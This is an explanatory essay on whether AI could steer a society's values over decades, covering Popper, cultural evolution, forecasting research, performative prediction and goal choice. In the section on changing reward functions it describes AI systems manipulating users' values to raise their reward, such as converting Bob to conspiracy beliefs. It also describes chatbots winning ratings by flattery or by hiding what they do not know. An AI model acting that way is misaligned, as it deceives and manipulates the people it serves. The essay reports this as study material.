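# AI and the steering of long-run social change: whether it can be done, and what it would do to human moral development

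## What steering a society means and what moral development is

Steering a society means deliberately acting over a long period to move its values, norms or institutions towards a chosen goal. The aim is to direct long-run social change, which is change in these things over decades or generations. Such changes include the end of legal slavery and the spread of schooling for girls. Governments, churches, schools and reform movements have long tried to steer societies, with uneven results. Artificial intelligence (AI) revives the subject because the same systems can forecast behaviour, talk with hundreds of millions of people every week, and help write the rules those people live under.

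Whether AI systems could steer a society is a separate question from whether the people living under their guidance would become morally better or worse. A program could hit its target even if people do right only while it runs. A program that missed its target might still affect people's judgement, because they would have spent decades taking advice from machines. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) adds that human values could gain more control over the future without making it better, since much depends on whose values they are.

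### A loop of four steps

The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* defines deliberate steering as effort on behalf of large-scale preferences, with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. In practice, steering repeats four steps: predict, choose a goal, act, then observe and correct. Suppose a country sets out to reduce cruelty to animals over fifty years, with AI helping throughout.

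The planners first need to forecast what will happen to farm animals if nobody intervenes, and what will happen under each policy they might try, such as a ban on cages or a subsidy for plant-based meat. A ban might push production abroad, and a forecast that covered only domestic farms would then overstate how much suffering the ban had prevented. Attitudes are harder to forecast than egg prices, and many of the people who will be voting in fifty years have not been born yet.

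Choosing a goal for a society is hard because the goal has to be stated precisely. "Less cruelty" could mean fewer animals in cages, less pain per animal, fewer animals killed, or a population that cares more about animals. A country that abolished cages while doubling the number of chickens it raises could succeed on one reading and fail on another. An AI system can work out which policies serve each goal, but that does not settle which goal is worth having.

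The planners can act through conversation or rules. In conversation, chatbots might discuss diet with their users or teach a school course on how animals live. Rules include laws, taxes and subsidies. Economists use the term "social planner" for a person or program that pursues a goal for a group by setting the rules or payments under which its members interact. A social planner doesn't need to change anyone's mind, since a tax on caged eggs, for example, affects even people who have never thought about hens.

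Finally, the planners inspect farms, survey attitudes, compare the results with the forecast and adjust the plan. This step fails if they measure the wrong thing. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) describes how Soviet planners judged factories by the quantity of raw materials they used, so the factories made bigger sofas, and chandeliers so heavy that they risked pulling loose from the ceiling. An animal program that counts convictions for cruelty could go wrong in the same way, since convictions also fall when inspectors stop visiting. If the effect of a school course on adult behaviour takes twenty years to show, the planners also have time for only two full attempts in fifty years.

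### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

The classic argument about how far anyone should try to steer a society comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* during the Second World War. Popper contrasted utopian social engineering, which remodels a whole society according to a blueprint, with piecemeal social engineering, which changes one institution at a time to fight a concrete evil and adjusts in light of the results. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, much of his case concerns feedback. If many institutions change at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. Remodelling a whole society also requires concentrated power, and rulers who have it tend to silence the critics who could have told them what was going wrong. When people then fail to behave as the blueprint requires, the planners set about "moulding"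 them to fit it. Popper thought utopian projects end up trying to change people in this way, and a program to make a population care more about animals has that aim from the start.

Alexander replies that Popper offers a false choice, because a reformer can treat a set of interlocking problems together without rebuilding everything. Popper also said that planners cannot have the knowledge they would need, but his reason was that they lack experience, which they might gain. Alexander still thinks Popper was probably right, because Soviet planners tried to gain that experience and failed. Alexander's reply does show that the strict choice is false, since farming, trade, diet and law interlock, and a fifty-year animal program that changed only one of them at a time would get stuck. But the feedback problem remains, and it grows with every extra change made at once.

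Humans have so far steered well only at small and medium scale. *On the emergence of history's reins* cites buildings and mass vaccination campaigns as successes, and names three barriers to anything larger. People understand long-run effects poorly, care more about the short term, and struggle to coordinate. Bigger attempts, such as the US constitution, the campaign against slavery and the rise of communism, all had important consequences that nobody expected. The essay also describes factory farming as an outcome that nobody chose. Many individuals wanted to eat meat, and markets responded by producing a system that many people find repugnant. The essay suggests that AI could lower the barriers by improving foresight and coordination, and that a force able to steer this well might keep its influence indefinitely. That is one route to value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes very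 hard to change, whether or not anyone intended it.

### How societies change when nobody steers

Deliberate choice seems to have shaped little of history, and Clarke and Whittlestone think competition shaped most of the rest. For example, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns largely did without firearms for over two centuries, then took them up again after 1853 to hold off Western colonisation, even though this went against the values of its elite.

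Competition of this kind is part of a broader process called cultural evolution, through which what people believe, value and do changes. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, breaks this process into variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population. Transmission is the passing of traits from one person to another through observation or teaching. Selection is the process by which some traits become more common because people adopt them at different rates. In the animal example, somebody invents a convincing meatless burger or a new argument about animal pain, other people learn about it from friends, parents or a cookbook, and it spreads or dies out depending on taste, price and who else has adopted it.

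Culture differs from genes in ways that matter for steering. People can take up a cultural trait from anyone, not only from their parents. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) points out that intelligent agents can design the process that selects which traits spread. A steerer is someone who tries to design that process for a whole society.

According to *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012), theories that model culture on natural selection have to treat people as passive imitators who hand on ready-made units, and they leave out what happens when a person thinks an idea through and changes it. This is a serious objection to theories in which new variants arise blindly. Brinkmann and colleagues don't assume that, because their notion of variation includes guided exploration. The objection still matters for morality, because a model of copying misses the views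 that people reach by reasoning.

AI already affects all three processes. The best-documented new variants come from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional play barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players copied AlphaGo's moves, but they also began to find moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those humans had played before.

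Such strategies can persist after contact with the machine ends. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment with thirty small populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations had three machines in their first generation, and the rest had none. The machines had a lasting effect on human problem-solving when they found strategies that people seldom discover but can easily learn and pass on. Unlike moral questions, Go and laboratory puzzles have a clear score, so neither result shows that a machine's moral ideas would spread in the same way.

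The scale of transmission is easier to establish. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an estimated 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. More than a billion people now use AI, and a few companies' models answer a large share of their questions. On selection, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithms that rank posts, videos and products as cultural gatekeepers that affect which ideas spread and may entrench particular norms. People also select among models, by rating their answers during training or by choosing one product over another, and the models they favour then influence more people.

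Very little of this is steering. A company that ranks videos to keep people watching doesn't need a view about what a society should value. *Technohybridism* (2026) borrows a comparison from the study of language, where change is the unintended sum of many intentional acts. Speakers only want to make themselves understood, but together they change the language. Text from AI systems now adds to that sum. Change in values over time that nobody chose is called value drift, and widely used AI could cause a good deal of it as a side effect.

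Steering a society means having a goal for it and adjusting one's actions to reach that goal. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers tuned chatbots to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the shifts were still there two weeks later. That influence was deliberate, though it was on individuals and for a short time. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that interacting with language models temporarily moved people's priorities towards personal concerns. If everyday use does the same without anybody intending it, the result is a side effect, and it could easily be larger than anything a deliberate program achieves. A developer that measures such a side effect, likes it and decides to keep it has come close to steering. Few could do this, because the most advanced models require capital, computing power and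 data that only a few corporations and states possess (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, 2026).

### Moral development in a person and in a society

Moral development is growth in moral judgement, motivation and character, either in a person over a lifetime or in a society over generations. Judgement is the ability to tell what is right in a given case, motivation is caring enough to do it, and character is a lasting tendency to do both.

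The best-known account of how moral judgement develops comes from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began publishing on it in the late 1950s. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas, most famously whether a man may steal a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife, and sorted the reasons they gave, rather than their answers, into six stages. At the lowest stages people reason from punishment and reward, at the middle stages from the approval of others and the law, and at the highest from principles they would hold even against the law. The scheme measures reasoning rather than behaviour, so a person who reasons well about the treatment of animals may still buy the cheapest eggs. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, compared people who take refuge in moral theory to a patient who listens carefully to the doctor and then disobeys every order.

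In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building, and that good lawmakers make citizens good by forming habits in them. So the tradition that cares most about character has never objected to guidance from above as such. But if practice builds moral skill, lack of practice may erode it, a loss called moral deskilling.

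The related term for a society is moral progress, which means a change for the better in its moral beliefs or practices, such as the abolition of slavery. Practices can improve without people themselves changing. If meat grown without animals became cheaper than chicken, cruelty to chickens would fall enormously even if nobody thought differently about them.

Steering might affect two kinds of freedom. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form values and act on them through their own reasoning. Collective self-determination means that a people shapes its rules and future through its own decisions.

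### Better behaviour and better character

Aristotle distinguishes a good act from a good agent. His example is that a person can write a correct sentence by chance, or "at the prompting of another person", without knowing any grammar. For a sentence or a house, it is enough that the product is good, but someone acts justly in the full sense only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a stable character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes this as the difference between doing a virtuous action and acting virtuously.

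Suppose a woman buys cage-free eggs because an AI assistant fills her basket, while her neighbour buys the same eggs because he has thought about how hens live and would pay more to keep them out of cages. The hens fare equally well, so to someone who cares only about the hens, the difference in motive doesn't matter while circumstances stay the same. It can matter if the assistant's settings change, or if fish farms start selling a species that no rule covers. The neighbour can then use his earlier thinking about animals to decide what to buy, but the woman may not have done any.

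Moral enhancement means making people morally better by technical means. It has to improve their own moral judgment, so a system that only gets them to act well does not count. The "Socratic" assistant that Clarke and Whittlestone discuss is a better candidate. It would supply evidence, clarify concepts, test the logic of an argument and make users aware of their own limitations, but leave the decision to them.

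Better behaviour might still lead to better character, since Aristotle thought that people become good only by repeatedly doing good acts. After twenty years, a law that allowed shops to sell only cage-free eggs might produce citizens who find cages repugnant, or it might equally produce citizens who have never thought about the matter. Farm inspections would give the same figures in both cases. Someone would have to ask people for their reasons, or lift the law and watch what they buy, to find out which had happened.

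## How values change without steering, and whether AI can predict the change

The effect of a fifty-year program to make a country kinder to animals is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The program may have achieved little if attitudes were already softening, but a lot if they were hardening, even if surveys showed no change. To judge a steering program, we therefore need some idea of how values change when nobody steers them, and whether the result would be good.

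### Competition and drift

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have kept the old way of life if they could have chosen, but Stone Age people had no way to make that choice together.

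Modern societies seem to have more room to keep values and practices that don't help them compete. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at a disadvantage, and some constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive edge. Vegetarianism has long been far more common in India than in China, and it is hard to see what advantage would explain the difference.

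Assadi gives two reasons why the slack may not last. First, income per person cannot grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, and once it stops growing, a rising population could push people back towards subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate the institutions that suit it badly, but that process could resume if technology settled down. More speculatively, if digital minds that can copy themselves competed for work, the most devoted workers would multiply, and traits that didn't help them work might vanish.

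Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that a community could ignore its rivals. Suppose each has a 50% chance of arising if the ones before it have failed. The chance that none arises is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Getting that figure below 1% requires about 80% confidence in each. The chance that none arises is a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future only if competition is certain to produce one when all three are missing, and the slack in modern societies gives some reason to doubt that. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

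The economist Robin Hanson also thinks competition between cultures is weak today, but worries it is too weak. *Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car that stays on the road only while the driver's corrections keep up with the bends. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and war, famine and disease removed the ones that went wrong. Now a single elite culture sets norms across the world, cultures rarely die, and admired activists push for large changes that have little to do with survival. Norms that people can't easily vary on their own then change at random or slide back towards what people naturally prefer. Hanson calls this form of value drift cultural drift.

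Hanson's clearest case is falling fertility. If it continues, population and innovation will decline, and small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, will eventually take over. At that rate, a group would multiply more than 32,000 times in three centuries.

In this argument, "maladaptive" means likely to shrink, not morally worse. Hanson answers that a culture has to survive to achieve anything else. That is a good reason to care about survival, but not to want whichever values survive best. The remedies Hanson considers are also grim: reviving poverty, war and disease, or splitting the world into insular groups. Hanson concedes that they would have severe downsides and might not work.

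### Security, institutions and argument

Neither account explains why so many changes of the past 250 years, such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women, look like improvements. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolution gave humans a flexible moral psychology. People who grow up among signs of danger from outsiders, such as infectious disease, raids or fights over scarce food, tend to keep their moral concern for their own group. People who grow up in safety, under institutions that let strangers cooperate, can extend it to foreigners, other races and even animals. These conditions make wider concern possible, but people also have to examine the norms they live by and drop those they can't justify.

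If Buchanan and Powell are right, the return to subsistence that Assadi describes would do moral as well as material damage, because it would bring back the conditions in which people distrust outsiders. A government could do similar damage by persuading people they are in danger when they aren't.

Sauer makes a bolder claim in *Moral Teleology*, that social change is biased towards moral improvement, though improvement is not guaranteed and has no final destination. Sauer attributes the bias to cultural evolution, because the process that filters which norms pass from one generation to the next is not morally neutral. As societies grow, they share the benefits of cooperation with more people and on fairer terms. Scientific findings discredit beliefs about differences between groups, and people who try new ways of living show others that the old rules were unnecessary. Institutions then preserve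 these gains, so people don't have to rediscover the case against slavery to live in a country without it.

Anyone who judges the past by present values is likely to conclude that history was heading towards the present. Sauer considers this objection of circularity and replies that our judgements of moral progress are not especially unreliable. Factory farming is a harder objection to answer, because it developed in rich, secure countries with strong institutions. Buchanan and Powell can answer that security allows wider moral concern but does not produce it. Factory farming is a bigger problem for Sauer, who expects a push towards moral progress.

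Sauer also sees progress as happening in institutions rather than individual minds, so a society could improve by this standard without its members getting better at moral judgement.

Sauer credits social movements with progress, while Hanson blames that sort of activism for drift. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether the societies that adopted the activists' changes have coped well since. They also disagree about whether survival or justice is the right test, which historical evidence can't settle. The disagreement matters for steering because a planner could easily break something that works if Sauer is right, but leaving things alone is also risky if Assadi or Hanson is right.

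### The arithmetic of a spreading value

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for use in genetics, splits any change in a population's average into two parts. It works for values as well as for genes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is 1 for a person who holds the value and 0 for a person who doesn't, so the average, z̄, is the share of people who hold it. Δz̄ is the change in that share from one round of learning to the next. A person has w learners, who can include children, pupils and followers, and w̄ is the average of w. In this simple version, each learner has one teacher. Δz is the average z of a person's learners minus that person's own z.

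The first term, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is the covariance between how many learners a person has and whether they hold the value, and it is positive when holders have more learners than other people. The second term measures change during transmission. E is the average over everyone, and the term is negative when learners drop the value their teachers held.

Suppose 40 people in every 100 hold the value that animals should not suffer for cheap food. Holders have 1.1 learners each and the others have 1.0, but 5% of the holders' learners drop the value. The average number of learners is 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.04. The covariance is 0.44 − 1.04 × 0.40 = 0.024, which divided by 1.04 is a gain of 2.3 percentage points. The transmission term is 0.4 × 1.1 × (−0.05) = −0.022, which divided by 1.04 is a loss of 2.1 points. The share therefore moves only from 40.0% to 40.2%. A direct count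 gives the same result, since the 40 holders have 44 learners, of whom 41.8 on average keep the value, out of 104 learners.

A survey would suggest that nothing much was going on, when in fact two sizeable forces were almost cancelling out. A steering system could act on either of them. Recommendation algorithms, schools and publishers affect whose views reach learners, and so change w. A chatbot that discusses animals with teenagers could affect whether they keep their parents' view, and so change Δz. It could also win over the learners of people who don't hold the value, which the example assumes never happens. Small changes to these rates matter a good deal if they last:

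| Change to the example | Share after one round | Share in the end, if the rates never change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 45% |
| Holders have 1.2 learners instead of 1.1 | 42.2% | 70% |
| 2% of holders' learners drop the value instead of 5% | 41.5% | 78% |
| 2% of other people's learners take the value up | 41.3% | 59% |
| 10% of holders' learners drop the value instead of 5% | 38.1% | 0% |

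The values in the last column can take a very long time to reach. If the rates don't change, the share takes about seventeen rounds to reach 42.5%. If a round is a human generation, that is about four centuries. If people pick up opinions from accounts they follow online, a round might last a few weeks.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. The spread of Assadi's farmers falls mainly under the first term, and Hanson's slide back towards human nature falls under the second. Someone who reasons their way to a new view also appears in the second term, but the equation doesn't show why they changed their mind. It also can't predict anything until somebody supplies next year's values of w and Δz.

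### How well people and models forecast

Social scientists have not been good at forecasting such trends. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a tournament in which 86 teams received 39 months of past data and predicted up to twelve measures of American society, month by month, for the year from May 2020. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three crude statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line through past data.

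The social scientists beat all three crude methods on only one of the twelve measures, openly stated bias about gender and careers. They did significantly better than the public on four. In a second tournament six months later, with newer data, 120 teams beat the crude methods on five measures, but they forecast polarisation much less accurately than the straight line did. Only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second, which suggests that luck played a large part. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, combined disciplines, and used simple models and past data.

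The first year of a pandemic was hard to forecast, and the experts might have done better in a quieter year. But a fifty-year program would have to get through several years like that one.

A planner also needs to know what a policy would change, and language models predict this better than they predict where a trend is going. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as participants who had seen different messages, then compared the average answers between messages. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that were not public before the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier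 version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of experts.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be seriously wrong, because correlation doesn't measure scale. If a model predicts effects of 10 and 4 points where the real effects are 5 and 2, the correlation is perfect, but both predictions are twice as large as they should be. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 made a similar error, putting effects at about double their real size, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

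The exaggeration may not matter for choosing the better of two messages, but it matters a lot for planning. In the example above, suppose a model predicts that a school course will cut the share of learners who drop the value from 5% to 1%, and the true effect is half as large, cutting it only to 3%. The planner would expect 89% of people to hold the value in the end, but the real figure would be 67%.

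Newer models seem to exaggerate less. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans for studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies from person to person). Effects in such studies are often small, so even guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of only 0.082. A line fitted through Astra's forecasts and the real results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no exaggeration.

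The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. Vivalt also cites a July 2026 Forecasting Research Institute report that AI models have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on a standard test. So the failures of 2020 are a poor guide to what forecasters can do now.

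Still, Vivalt's models were given detailed descriptions, and their forecasts tended to be better when the descriptions were longer. Nobody can describe the next fifty years of a country's moral life in as much detail as a researcher can describe a trial of cash grants.

### Simulated people and their biases

Values spread through groups, so a planner would want to simulate groups too. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o reproduce experiments in which people made foreign-policy decisions alone, as equals in a group, or as advisers to a leader. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is about lives lost rather than lives saved. In five of the six group comparisons, the simulated and human effects were in the same direction.

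Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, simulated a game in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. The simulation got the direction of the known effects right but often exaggerated their size. In another test, simulated students facing strict deadlines and hard assignments cheated only after the researchers added a private room where they could talk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test a policy on simulated citizens, because real people get around rules in ways the designers never thought of.

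Predictions about particular people are much weaker. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that were each given a long record of one person's answers and meant to respond as that person would. The figures here come from InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the work. Each of the 1,784 participants had a record of about 128,000 characters, and the test covered 164 new questions. On a 0-to-1 accuracy scale, the twins scored 0.748, a model given only 14 basic facts such as age and income scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' was only about 0.2.

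The twins tended to give stereotyped answers. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views, and they expressed more trust in other people than their human originals did. Ashokkumar and colleagues found smaller gaps of this kind, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. A planner who relied on such simulations would know least about people with unusual opinions. This matters because new moral views usually start as unusual opinions.

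The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments, which found that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the loss grows with each new generation. Vivalt, by contrast, found that newer models tend to be better at forecasting. The two findings may be compatible, since imitating a participant and predicting the result of a study are different tasks. If so, planners should ask models for forecasts directly rather than use them to simulate crowds of citizens.

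Guilbeault and colleagues are more hopeful about predicting whole populations, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. They cite a study in which GPT-3, whose training data came from before the COVID-19 pandemic, predicted the arguments that Republicans and Democrats would later make about vaccine mandates. But party loyalty in the United States is unusually strong, and they expect prediction to work best where established categories such as party constrain what people think.

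Hardly any of this evidence concerns values over decades. Researchers can test a fifty-year forecast without waiting fifty years only by using the past. ProgressGym, a 2024 set of tests that uses nine centuries of text, includes the task of predicting moral change. Such forecasts are also hard to score. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, points out that a count of ballots is much more real than the percentage of voters who would choose a candidate if asked today. "How much people care about animals" is vaguer than either, so two honest judges could disagree about whether a forecast of it had come true.

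### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Better data and models could shrink all of these errors, but Karl Popper argued that one obstacle would remain however good the forecasters became. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. He added that nobody can predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, because anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. It follows that nobody can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper applied this argument to any predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine".

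Moral change depends on new ideas too. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* came out in 1975 and influenced the animal movement for decades. A forecaster who could have set out its full argument in 1970 would, in effect, have written the book. But the forecaster might reasonably have expected someone to write something like it soon, and Popper's argument doesn't rule out that kind of prediction. Guilbeault and colleagues describe methods that map scientific papers by their content and citations. These methods can help predict which papers will be influential and where two scientists will make the same discovery at nearly the same time. But someone could predict roughly where an idea will appear without knowing what it is or whom it will persuade.

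A very capable AI system might already know things that people will discover only in thirty years, and could then forecast those discoveries. But it still could not forecast its own future discoveries. As AI improves and makes more of the discoveries that change a society, this limit may matter more in practice. A planner can work around the limit only by forecasting again after each surprise.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

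The other obstacle arises when people hear the forecast. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). The distribution of outcomes then depends on which model people use, whereas ordinary statistics assumes that it stays the same whatever the model predicts. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best possible forecast of the world that results from using it.

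Suppose 30% of a country would support a ban on cages if nobody published a forecast, and each point in a published forecast adds half a point of support because people like to be on the winning side. A forecast of 30% would be right if it stayed private, but publishing it would raise support to 30 + 15 = 45%. If the forecaster then published 45%, support would rise to 52.5%, and publishing that figure would raise it to 56.25%. The corrections approach 60%, the one forecast that is still right after it is published, since it adds 30 points to the original 30. They converge only because each extra point in the forecast adds less than a point of support. If people responded more strongly, each correction could make the next error larger.

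Guilbeault and colleagues think that AI makes this problem much worse. For example, a pollster finds a new cluster of voters, campaigns write messages for them, and the messages change what those voters think, so a poll that was accurate when taken becomes a poor forecast. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and suggest that the better tools get at measuring a culture, the worse they get at predicting where it will go. The feedback is real, but the example of the cages suggests that the comparison is too strong. A forecaster who knew how people respond to forecasts could publish 60% straight away and be right. Experiments can measure these responses, and AI can help run them, so better AI can reduce this kind of error. Reducing it would be harder if many forecasters and campaigns were reacting to one another at once.

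A forecaster who understands perfectly how people respond may still have to choose between equally accurate forecasts. Suppose instead that some people support the ban only if they expect it to win. If the published forecast is below 50%, support will be 30%, and if it is 50% or more, support will be 60%. A forecast of 30% would come true, and so would one of 60%, so whoever chooses which to publish also decides whether most of the country will support the ban.

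## Choosing the goal when the steering changes people's values

A planner who can choose between two forecast outcomes needs some way to tell which is better. The planner could ask people, but a program that changes people's values also changes their answers. Those who start the program and those who grow up under it may judge the same result by such different standards that one group welcomes what appals the other. Better forecasting doesn't remove this shifting-standard problem.

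Suppose the generation that starts the animal program, the founders, wants to abolish cages but sees nothing wrong with eating animals that have lived well. Fifty years later their heirs run the country. The program could end in any of these ways:

| Result after fifty years | Founders' verdict | Heirs' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cages are gone, and the heirs think as the founders did | Approve | Approve |
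| Cages are gone and farms still sell meat, but the heirs have come to think all meat is wrong | Approve | Reject |
| The heirs have banned meat | Reject | Approve |
| Cages remain, and the heirs have learned not to mind them | Reject | Approve |

A ban on meat and a population's learned acceptance of cages get the same pair of verdicts, so the pattern of approval doesn't distinguish them. Many people who care about animals would call the ban progress and the acceptance corruption, but they would be relying on their own view of animals.

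### When a system can change its own target

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. The system takes an action a in a state of the world s, which leads to a new state s′. A reward function R scores each step, and the system learns to make the total as high as possible. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world. The total to maximise is

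Σ R(s, a, s′; θ)

added up over all the steps. Nobody can calculate it without first deciding which θ to use.

In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now scores the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. What the system should do depends entirely on which Bob does the scoring:

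| Objective | Whose values score each step | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he started as one |
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | Converts him if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one step |

Real-time reward can favour converting Bob, even though it seems to respect what people want at each moment. The second exposure makes up for the reward lost in converting him, and the third puts the system ahead. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time work roughly like this. Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can get a better rating by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the reader or hiding what it doesn't know.

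An AI could change people's values to meet its goal without any malice. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than nagging her to eat well, and Alice would end up truly satisfied. Similarly, if the animal program aims for public approval in fifty years, persuading people not to mind cages may be easier than rebuilding every henhouse.

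Making the system short-sighted only partly solves the problem. A system that looks one step ahead has no incentive to spend weeks changing anyone's values, but it will still serve clickbait, which raises engagement now and destroys trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. Carroll and colleagues also tried a much stricter rule, under which the system may act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of values they could come to hold. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. It would be even more restrictive for a country, where it would forbid abolishing slavery because the values the country could come to hold include some that defend it.

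Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each one either encouraged unwanted influence or risked being too cautious to be useful. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a version of Bob's story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, the system could be teaching him a difficult subject that he hates at first and later loves. The planners therefore need a judgement that the formal model doesn't contain to separate education from manipulation.

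### Holding to present values

Planners can keep the target from moving by asking the founders at the start what they want and steering towards that, whatever the heirs come to think. Unlike people not yet born, the founders can at least agree to the program or refuse it. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, add that those who try to reflect prevailing norms can claim a sort of democratic legitimacy, although majority votes make an awkward training target for other reasons.

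But people's present values include mistakes. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot built around the preferences he had when he signed up. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to doubt them. The same thing can happen to a country. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether slavery should end if that was the result. A steering program faithful to their values would have tried to prevent interracial marriage.

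Kenward and Sinclair expect that machines giving moral guidance will hold norms in place even if nobody plans it. People trust systems that agree with them, so companies have a reason to build systems that do. The more moral decisions people hand to such systems, the less chance reformers have of reaching those people. There is a precedent in English employment law, which kept rules written for masters and servants long after those relationships had changed, partly because newer rules relied on the old ones.

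A fixed target does not guarantee that the system will leave people's values alone, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step would score −10 by his new standards. A country could end up in the same position if its founders wanted a return to small farms and their descendants came to hate farming once they had to do it.

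### What people would want if they knew more

People can also be wrong about what serves their own values. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If we follow his decision and hand him box A, he won't get what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity and to moral as well as factual questions. A very powerful AI system would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

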